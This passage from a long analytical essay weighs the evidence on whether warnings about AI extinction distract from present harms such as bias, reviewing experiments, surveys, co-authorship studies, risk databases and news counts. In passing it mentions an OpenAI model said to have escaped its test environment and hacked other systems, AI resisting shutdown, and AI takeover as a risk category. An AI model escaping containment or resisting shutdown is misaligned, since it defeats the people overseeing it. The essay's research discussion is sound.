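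The size of the effect matters because almost anything could slightly raise the chance of collapse. In the calculation above, a harm that raised the yearly chance from 0.01% to 0.0101% would add about 0.01 percentage points over a century. Multiplying even an invented percentage like this by eight billion lives could justify nearly any project, much as in Pascal's mugging. The biased hiring tool might contribute to a collapse by making people resentful and distrustful, but nobody has shown that its contribution is large enough to matter. With these requirements, "existential" still excludes most harms.

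### One cause, two kinds of outcome

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, social harm and existential catastrophe are different outcomes that can have the same causes. Suppose the company sells surveillance software to a government. Its ethics officer would list the loss of privacy as an ethical risk, but the software might also help a regime stay in power permanently. As with the pathogen, this entry needs a separate probability for each outcome.

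To catch dangers that fall between the two categories, Kasirzadeh proposes that many bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI development. She also calls the division between ethical and existential risks "epistemically unsound". That criticism goes too far if it means giving up the distinction, because her own hypothesis needs the word "existential" to describe what the smaller harms could lead to. Her argument is better as an objection to sorting causes into two groups and assigning them to separate sets of people who never talk to each other.

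Connecting the categories also carries a danger, because a company might then rank social harms only by their contribution to existential risk. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has a legitimate complaint even if the tool adds nothing to the chance of collapse, but that ranking would put the harm to her near the bottom.

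## Surveys and experiments on whether one worry displaces another

One form of the distraction argument is the fear that a rejected applicant's complaint will get low priority. Researchers can test parts of this argument because it includes a prediction about how people will react to warnings about extinction.

### Limited attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accept that a rogue AI could conceivably cause extinction, and they do not want research on it to stop. They object to making this risk a "global priority", as the 2023 extinction statement proposed. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from others about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can take over public debate. The essay compares rogue AI to an asteroid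 strike, a known danger on which humanity spends little because problems such as climate change are more pressing.

Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that prioritizing known harms does not hinder work on existential risk. For instance, training people to spot manipulation by today's chatbots might also protect them from a future system that tried to talk them into building it power plants. But rules written for superintelligence may do nothing about present problems, or may make them worse. Restricting the open release of models, for example, could help prevent an uncontrollable AI but also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

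The asymmetry is hard to defend if attention is finite. A regulator that assigns all its inspectors to hiring tools has none left to test whether a powerful model resists being shut down. Richards and colleagues can answer that extinction is very unlikely and that people would see it coming, since a rogue AI would first need something like a fully automated economy. Their argument then depends more on that forecast than on the limits of attention, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could use the same limits to argue for the opposite priority.

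In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) explain why extinction might get more attention than other concerns. It makes headlines, so people repeat it and give it too much weight. Technology companies also have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about the ethics of products they profit from. Jecker and colleagues think the focus on extinction by AI sidelines bias, privacy, AI's possible benefits, such as new antibiotics, and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons. They still want people to take existential risk seriously as one concern among several. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how ordinary harms look trivial beside annihilation: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

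In the 2023 editorial that Price criticised, *Nature*'s editors were more concerned with who gains from talk of doomsday. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, they argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

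### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Some of the money could also go towards solving present problems.
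- Executives who dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries had the same prominence, and they usually played risks down.
- Companies that steer discussion towards future risks. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, so companies do respond to present harms that damage their brands.
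- Politicians who legislate for future AI. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for people worried about present harms but useless against extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

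The reply that ChatGPT explains the investment is probably right. The comparison with tobacco shows only that AI executives would be influential anyway, and warning about extinction might still add to their influence. The example of California's governor involves only one politician. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing interest in present harms as evidence against distraction. However, interest in bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A trend alone cannot show whether it would have, but an experiment can because it has a control group.

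### Concern, money and policy time

The distraction argument may be that attention to existential risk takes away public concern, money or lawmakers' time. These are not equally scarce. Public concern can grow, as Häggström pointed out. A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between projects, although alarm about extinction may attract new donors. Lawmakers' time is the hardest to expand, because a legislature sits for a limited number of days. An article in Scientific American makes this version of the argument, accusing AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

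One version of the argument can also be true while another is false. Voters might go on worrying about their jobs while ministers spend their time discussing superintelligence with AI executives. Experiments on the public therefore test the least plausible version.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York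 Times*.

In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, and they came to suspect that it mixed up how likely a problem was with how much it would matter. In Study 2, in May, they therefore asked 3,000 people, half of them British, to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

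The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on people's ratings, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
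| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
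| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make present harms seem less likely, and in Study 1 they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms too. This fits the idea that alarm about one danger can increase alarm about other dangers.

The only result that points towards distraction is the 0.42 fall in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value just misses the usual threshold, but the result deserves some attention because the BMJ's point about contrast predicts it. Someone who has just read about annihilation might still expect biased hiring tools but think they matter less.

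Study 3 is a better reason to discount the result. It had more participants, and the effect was a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This interval excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. The simple average of the two effects is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether British readers react differently.

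The claim in the paper's title that these narratives "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. The more careful claim in its text is that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

In Study 3, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd if they had extinction in mind, since hardly anyone would call misinformation equally bad. Perhaps they gave a high score to anything serious. If so, the impact scale can't easily show whether extinction makes other harms seem minor.

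The experiments also measure what people say soon after reading five headlines, while the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. The extinction statement was already eight months old by February 2024, so if coverage of it had distracted the public, it would have distracted the control group too, and the comparison would miss the effect. Participants can also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. A closer test would ask grant officers or legislative staff to divide a fixed budget after reading one set of headlines or the other.

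A longer exposure can change beliefs more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event of about an hour, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would cause extinction and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the study that tested his own arguments. The survey did not ask about present harms, so it does not show whether worry about bias or jobs changed.

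### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have a practical reason to compare the two kinds of risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages in each.

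Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last among most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They want the public to demand rules that reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and they address fellow members of the AI safety community who were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They suggest that most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They advise campaigning on jobs and children and using the resulting pressure to get AI regulated.

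If people find extinction the least compelling of six themes, it seems unlikely to be drawing public attention away from everything else. The finding even suggests the opposite effect, with people who fear extinction paying for campaigns about unemployment.

Participants could only compare messages with one another, so some theme had to come last even if all of them were persuasive. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. And choosing a message as compelling is much easier than signing a petition or calling a representative.

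The result is also weak evidence about lawmakers. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public does not treat an issue as important, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. Officials could therefore spend a great deal of time on extinction risk even if voters care little about it.

Campaigners may not have to choose between the themes. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. One argument for safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes, using present harms to make later ones believable. Focus groups are small, and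 these were meant to develop a message, not to test a theory.

### What people name when researchers ask

Surveys can show which dangers people worry about, but the answers depend heavily on the question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 and let them answer in their own words. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to choose from a list of 24 risks. This was part of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Among the public, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 Americans, and Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries.

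| Survey | Question | Extinction or loss of control | Present or nearer harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% | Misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, bias 4.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI experts | Which three risks concern you most over the next five years? (paraphrased) | Dangerous capabilities 21.6% | Disinformation and influence 22.1% |
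| *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, US public | Fears in people's own words | AI becoming uncontrollable, 49 mentions | Jobs 144 mentions, misinformation 55, bias 26 |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, public in five countries | Whether people are concerned | Loss of control, about 60% | Relationships 60%, jobs 57% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. The figure shows that few researchers consider extinction their main worry, but it doesn't make extinction a fringe concern, any more than the 4.5% for bias makes bias one. The most common answers were malicious use, at 10.6%, and misuse, at 9.9%, which could include anything from a fake video to a biological weapon.

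The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk, and the three together total up to 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because more people worried about control or alignment. Combining bias, privacy and inequality in the same way gives up to 12.3%. The low response rate, 7.6%, is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

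A question about "one thing" also forces people to choose, so someone who is very worried about both bias and extinction can name only one. The answers show people's priorities, but they cannot show that one worry reduces the other.

Questions that name extinction get very different answers. When the research group AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer to this version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had refused to take part because many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. His objection is reasonable, since asking for a probability invites people to treat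 a danger as real. Still, the two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry most about misuse that is already happening.

It is even easier to get people to agree with a statement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely U.S. voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 84% wanted Congress to make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. In the same poll, support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described that oversight.

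Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Jecker and colleagues cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists as evidence that most are concerned about immediate risks and not existential ones. But the poll was about the use of AI in science, and the worries it recorded, such as fraud and irreproducible research, do not show what those scientists think about extinction.

Saeri and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having experts rate very different risks on the same severity scale, from 1 to 5. The five highest averages, all between 3.44 and 3.49, include those for dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power and false information. If AI developers and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. "Catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more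 than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds are far from equivalent, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and a loss of $100 billion is nowhere near extinction. Still, the experts rated some familiar dangers about as severe as some futuristic ones.

The American public's answers in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* are similarly mixed. People mentioned loss of control over AI almost twice as often as bias, but they mentioned jobs nearly three times as often as loss of control. Someone could therefore cite these answers to show that the public fears a takeover more than ethical problems, or less, depending on whether the comparison is with bias or with jobs.

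### The untested word

All of these studies vary or measure the danger that people have in mind. No published experiment appears to vary the word "ethical" by calling the same danger an "ethical risk" for some people and a "safety risk" or an "existential risk" for others. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tests whether describing AI in human-like language changes people's views. Before and after reading a packet of text, participants answered questions on topics including loss of human control, job losses and who is responsible for harm. Researchers could use the same design to test risk labels by keeping the description of the danger constant and changing only its heading.

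O'Donovan and colleagues filed 2.4% of answers under "ethics", a category for general moral concerns, such as the complaint that AI "has no ethics or morals". Bias, privacy and existential risk each had a separate category. Because the survey team chose these categories, they offer a small clue about how researchers use the word, but they are not evidence of what a company director or a civil servant would understand by "ethical risk".

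## What counts of papers, risk lists and news show

The categories chosen before counting research papers, risk lists or news stories can strongly affect the result. A study that sorts every paper into "ethics" or "safety" will find two groups however much the papers have in common.

### Papers that ignore the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety to see how often each field deals with the other's ideas. Of the papers they classified, 95.4% do not engage substantially with the other field.

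Papers were assigned to a field mainly by where they had appeared. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A paper counted as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both.

A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field, so the 95.4% does not mean that researchers have never heard of it. These references are usually made in passing, and a passing mention scores only 2. There was no reason to mention the other field in many of the remaining papers. For example, someone who makes a face classifier more accurate for darker-skinned women does not need to discuss whether a future AI system would resist being switched off. The figure also lacks a comparison with other neighbouring fields. Few people would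 call it a divide if 95% of papers on heart surgery ignored the debates in cancer research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications. At first they agreed with it only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are less independent of the model. The check also included only 100 of the roughly 3,370 disengaged papers. If the model had misclassified 1% of all the disengaged papers, about 34 would be in the wrong group, but the headline figure would still be about 94%.

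Of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, 72 present both fields' concerns together without discussing the other field's positions, 59 try to connect the fields, and 32 reject the other field's approach outright. Of those 32, 26 are ethics papers. This gives some support to Häggström's impression that most of the hostility comes from AI ethics, although 26 papers are only about 1.5% of the ethics papers in the collection.

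As one would expect, racial disparities, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves and collusion between AI systems appear almost only in the safety papers. An ethics officer who learned the job from the ethics conferences would know what to do about the biased hiring tool but would have read very little about an AI takeover.

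Both fields study systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often from different angles. Suppose a hiring tool assesses applicants unlike those in its training data. A safety researcher would tend to measure how much accuracy the tool loses, while an ethics researcher would ask whether it loses more for some groups than for others. Someone should do both, because fixing one problem can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.

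Even the papers that connect the fields rarely address such technical conflicts. About 30% of them discuss moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of them works on making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

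The overall figure is higher than the figure for either safety researchers (73.5%) or ethics researchers (68.2%) because a collaboration between the fields lowers both fields' figures but counts only once in the total. For each collaboration between the fields, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations stay within a field.

Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort papers into safety and ethics, and some of the keywords could have gone on either list. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, although ethics researchers also use it when they discuss explaining a refused loan to the applicant. "Job automation" is an ethics keyword and "AI misuse" a safety one. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model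 was much better at removing irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human judges more than 90% of the time, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to tell safety from ethics.

The instructions for the language model may also have widened the gap, because they described safety as a set of technical challenges and ethics as the study of AI's societal, moral and philosophical implications. A new method for making a chatbot produce less harmful content counted as safety, even if that content was racist abuse. Some of the gap could therefore be between engineers and social scientists, who might seldom write together regardless of which risks they study.

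Another part of the gap comes from the method, which labels authors by their papers, including the papers they wrote together. If two people write a paper full of safety keywords, both become more likely to be labelled "safety", and their collaboration is then more likely to count as one within the field. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but this does not correct the problem, because shuffled labels no longer depend on the shared papers.

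Authors count as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all their keywords come from one list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, because any keyword in it would stop one of them from being pure. So the 83.1% must rest on a looser division that assigns at least some "mixed" authors, who are about half of those in the network, to one side or the other. How they are assigned could change the figure considerably.

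The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The results section has a slightly different finding, that the 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 86.4%. In most research networks a few prolific people connect almost everybody, so the 88.1% is weak evidence that the link between ethics and safety is especially fragile.

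Distances in the network are similarly hard to interpret. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The same number of steps connects two ethics researchers in only 15.0% of cases, so ethics researchers seem to be scattered, not just cut off from safety researchers.

Despite these problems, the gap is probably real. The two studies sorted papers differently, and random sorting errors would usually make a gap look smaller. But neither percentage measures the gap's size well, and a gap between two groups of researchers does not show that the word "ethical" caused it.

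### A list of risk lists

Companies and governments are more likely to use a ready-made list of risks than to read thousands of papers. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of such lists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Version 4, released in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

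Slattery and his co-authors found that some frameworks sort risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do, and that no single scheme could accommodate both. They therefore classify each risk twice. The first classification is by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after people start using the system. The second places the risk in one of seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

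The four entries on the company's register would probably be classified as follows. The last column gives the share of all classified risks with the same cause.

| Entry | Cause | Domain | Risks with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | AI, unintentional, after release | Discrimination and toxicity | 14% |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | AI, unintentional, after release | Discrimination and toxicity, as harmful content | 14% |
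| Help in designing a pathogen | Human, intentional, after release | Malicious actors and misuse | 18% |
| AI system that seizes control | AI, intentional, after release | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 5% |

"Intentional" here means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. A takeover can therefore be intentional even if no human wanted it.

None of the seven domains is called "ethical" or "existential". Unfair treatment is listed under discrimination, but unequal access to AI's benefits is under socioeconomic harm. The extreme risks are even more spread out, with separate subdomains for AI systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, weapons, the concentration of power and reckless competition between developers. Opaque decision-making, a classic concern of AI ethics, is in the same domain as an AI takeover.

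This arrangement avoids the quarrel over the two names, and an officer who used the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues suggest, would find the takeover on it. But the checklist would not show that the takeover was worse than the hiring tool, because the database does not record how likely or severe a risk is. The database also does not record how risks interact, so the checklist would leave out the route Kasirzadeh describes from many small harms to a collapse.

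Most of the original frameworks are far less complete, and on average they cover only eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters include something from the AI system safety domain, but some of these may not mention losing control of AI, because the domain also includes ordinary malfunctions.

The number of entries for a risk shows how often writers list it, not how much it matters. A risk copied across ten frameworks can count ten times. The database search looked for documents with "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in the title, abstract or keywords. A list of "ethical issues" that used none of these words could easily be missing from the database unless an expert suggested it or another document cited it.

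### What an older list of "ethical and social risks" left out

The most cited list in the database is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2021. Kasirzadeh was a co-author. A revised version from 2022 covers six areas of risk: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from interaction between people and computers, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

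Slattery and his co-authors used the 2022 version as the starting point for their own domains and added risks that did not fit. The most common additions were attacks on AI systems, failures of governance such as races between developers, and failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals. The best-known list of ethical and social risks therefore left out most of what people fear about an AI takeover.

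This omission illustrates the complaint that "ethical risk" hides extinction, but it has an innocent explanation. Weidinger's group was writing about language models, which in 2021 could do little besides produce text. The omission would be much harder to justify in a list for today's AI agents, and anyone who still uses the old headings may not notice that extinction is missing.

Omitting a category from a risk list also distorts later counts. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI models. When they sorted the risks into the MIT domains, 44% were about discrimination and toxicity and 37% were about system failures. When they used the DeepMind headings, which have no place for system failures, more than 62% fell under "representation and toxicity", so the same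 model cards seemed to show much more concern about prejudice and abuse.

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks developers list in model cards, the risks researchers list in the MIT database (an earlier version with 967 risks), and the actual harms the AI Incident Database records from news reports. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks researchers list, but 4% of the incidents and less than 2% of the risks developers list. Malicious use, mostly fraud and manipulation, accounts for 22% of the incidents but 4% of the risks developers list.

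AI systems that pursue their own goals account for less than 1% of the risks developers list and less than 1% of the incidents. The developers' low share shows a lack of interest, or perhaps a belief that the danger does not apply to a small model uploaded for others to use. The low share of incidents is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because a database of past harms could include early warnings of a takeover but never an extinction.

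### What the news counts as "ethical"

News coverage might show how the wider public encounters these categories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that existential risks made up 3.5% of the negative impacts of AI in English-language news and "ethical" risks 2.3%. The categories do not support the conclusion that journalists worry more about extinction than about ethics.

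The researchers began with 1.2 million online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained terms such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They limited the sample to national news outlets that had a political bias rating, and could download only about a quarter of the remaining articles, partly because of paywalls. This left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, 43% of them from the United States. The language model GPT-4o found and summarised 47,731 negative impacts in 16,312 of the articles.

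Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the impacts by hand, using an existing taxonomy based on the policies of governments and companies. When an impact did not fit, they created a new category. GPT-4o then labelled the rest. The table below shows seven of the 12 main categories. As in the original tables, asterisks mark the categories that the researchers added, not statistical significance.

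| Category | What it includes | Share of impacts | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, political misuse, damage to journalism | 31.1% | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, fundamental rights, crime | 19.2% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive* | Mental health, over-reliance, loss of human qualities | 7.0% | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate, sexual content, violence and weapons | 4.9% | 8.3% |
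| Existential* | Human extinction, collapse of civilisation | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Ethical* | Unequal access to AI, with a focus on fairness, accountability and transparency | 2.3% | Not calculated |
| Environmental* | Energy use, emissions, damage from mining | 1.2% | 1.9% |

Both "existential" and "ethical" have an asterisk. The original taxonomy, based on eight government and 16 company policies, had neither category at any level.

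The "ethical" category is even narrower than the usual narrow sense of the term. It mainly covers unequal access to AI and general complaints about fairness or accountability, because discrimination and privacy are both under "legal and rights-related". None of the four entries on the company's register would clearly be "ethical". The hiring tool would probably count as a legal risk, the chatbot as a cognitive risk and the pathogen as a content safety risk.

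The hand-labelled sample allows a fairer comparison. It contains 38 existential impacts, 3.6% of the sample, and 28 ethical ones. Adding the 37 impacts about discrimination and the 72 about privacy to the ethical ones gives 137, or 13% of the sample, which roughly matches the narrow sense of "ethical risk". In the broad sense, almost everything in the table would count, including extinction. Depending on the definition, ethics can therefore seem to get less space in the news than extinction, more than three times as much, or nearly all of it.

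GPT-4o was also bad at identifying ethical impacts. It found only 57% of the impacts that the researchers had labelled "ethical", and they had given that label to fewer than half of the impacts it called "ethical". Allaham and colleagues therefore left the category out of their main analysis. The model did much better with existential risks, finding 95% of them, although a quarter of the impacts it labelled "existential" were something else.

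The instructions for GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, also mistakenly give "existential threats" the definition of ethical risk, which refers to fairness, accountability and transparency. The model presumably relied on the category's name, because it could hardly have found 95% of the existential impacts using that definition. But if the researchers used the instructions as printed, GPT-4o may have classified some complaints about fairness as existential threats.

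Existential risks appear in 7.2% of the articles but make up 3.5% of the impacts, because an article contains almost three impacts on average. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The highest figure, 23.1%, is for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but it comes from very few articles.

Allaham and his co-authors conclude that the news concentrates on present, tangible risks and shows little sign of a general turn to doomsday stories. This seems right for the period as a whole. But the analysis combines almost three years of news, so it cannot show whether stories about extinction pushed out stories about bias in the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023.

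### Attention after the spring of 2023

Testing for that kind of displacement requires figures from before and after spring 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement made news. Such figures exist for policy, web searches, social media and grants, but most end later in 2023.

Policymakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extreme risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing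 bias and misinformation.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring than in the months before, but ChatGPT had also made people more interested in AI generally. One can try to separate the effect of this general interest from that of interest in existential risk with a simple causal model, which assumes that searches for a topic depend on both and on other influences that are independent of one another. With search data from January 2022 onwards, the model gives an estimate for each of 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms.

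For ten of the 14, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk could be zero. It is positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and for Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru. It is negative for the other two. When searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches for "copyright" fall by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Copyright is a poor test because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI. The fall for "AI ethics" is small, but it is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

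None of these estimates is reliable, because they assume independent influences, which is almost certainly false. A Senate hearing or a new product could make people search for both extinction and bias in the same week. The shared cause would then appear in the model as an effect of one on the other.

Several critics of the AI industry, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring. This may show that alarm about extinction also brought attention to present harms. But journalists often asked these critics to respond to the warnings about extinction, so some of the new followers may have been interested in that argument rather than in their work on bias.

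Grants bear more directly on the distraction argument. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

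These grants make it unlikely that funders abandoned the field immediately. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have started considering some of these before the spring. The two recipients are also among the best-known organisations of their kind, and a smaller group might have found it harder to raise money.

Model cards can be compared over a longer period. In Rao and her co-authors' snapshot from October 2022, developers wrote most often about system failures, followed by discrimination and toxicity. By July 2024 the order had reversed. Developers' interest in bias, at least, seems to have lasted through a year of headlines about extinction. But over the same period, the share of model cards with any section on risks fell from 17% to 14%, and most of those sections were blank templates or copies.

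## How governments file and name these risks

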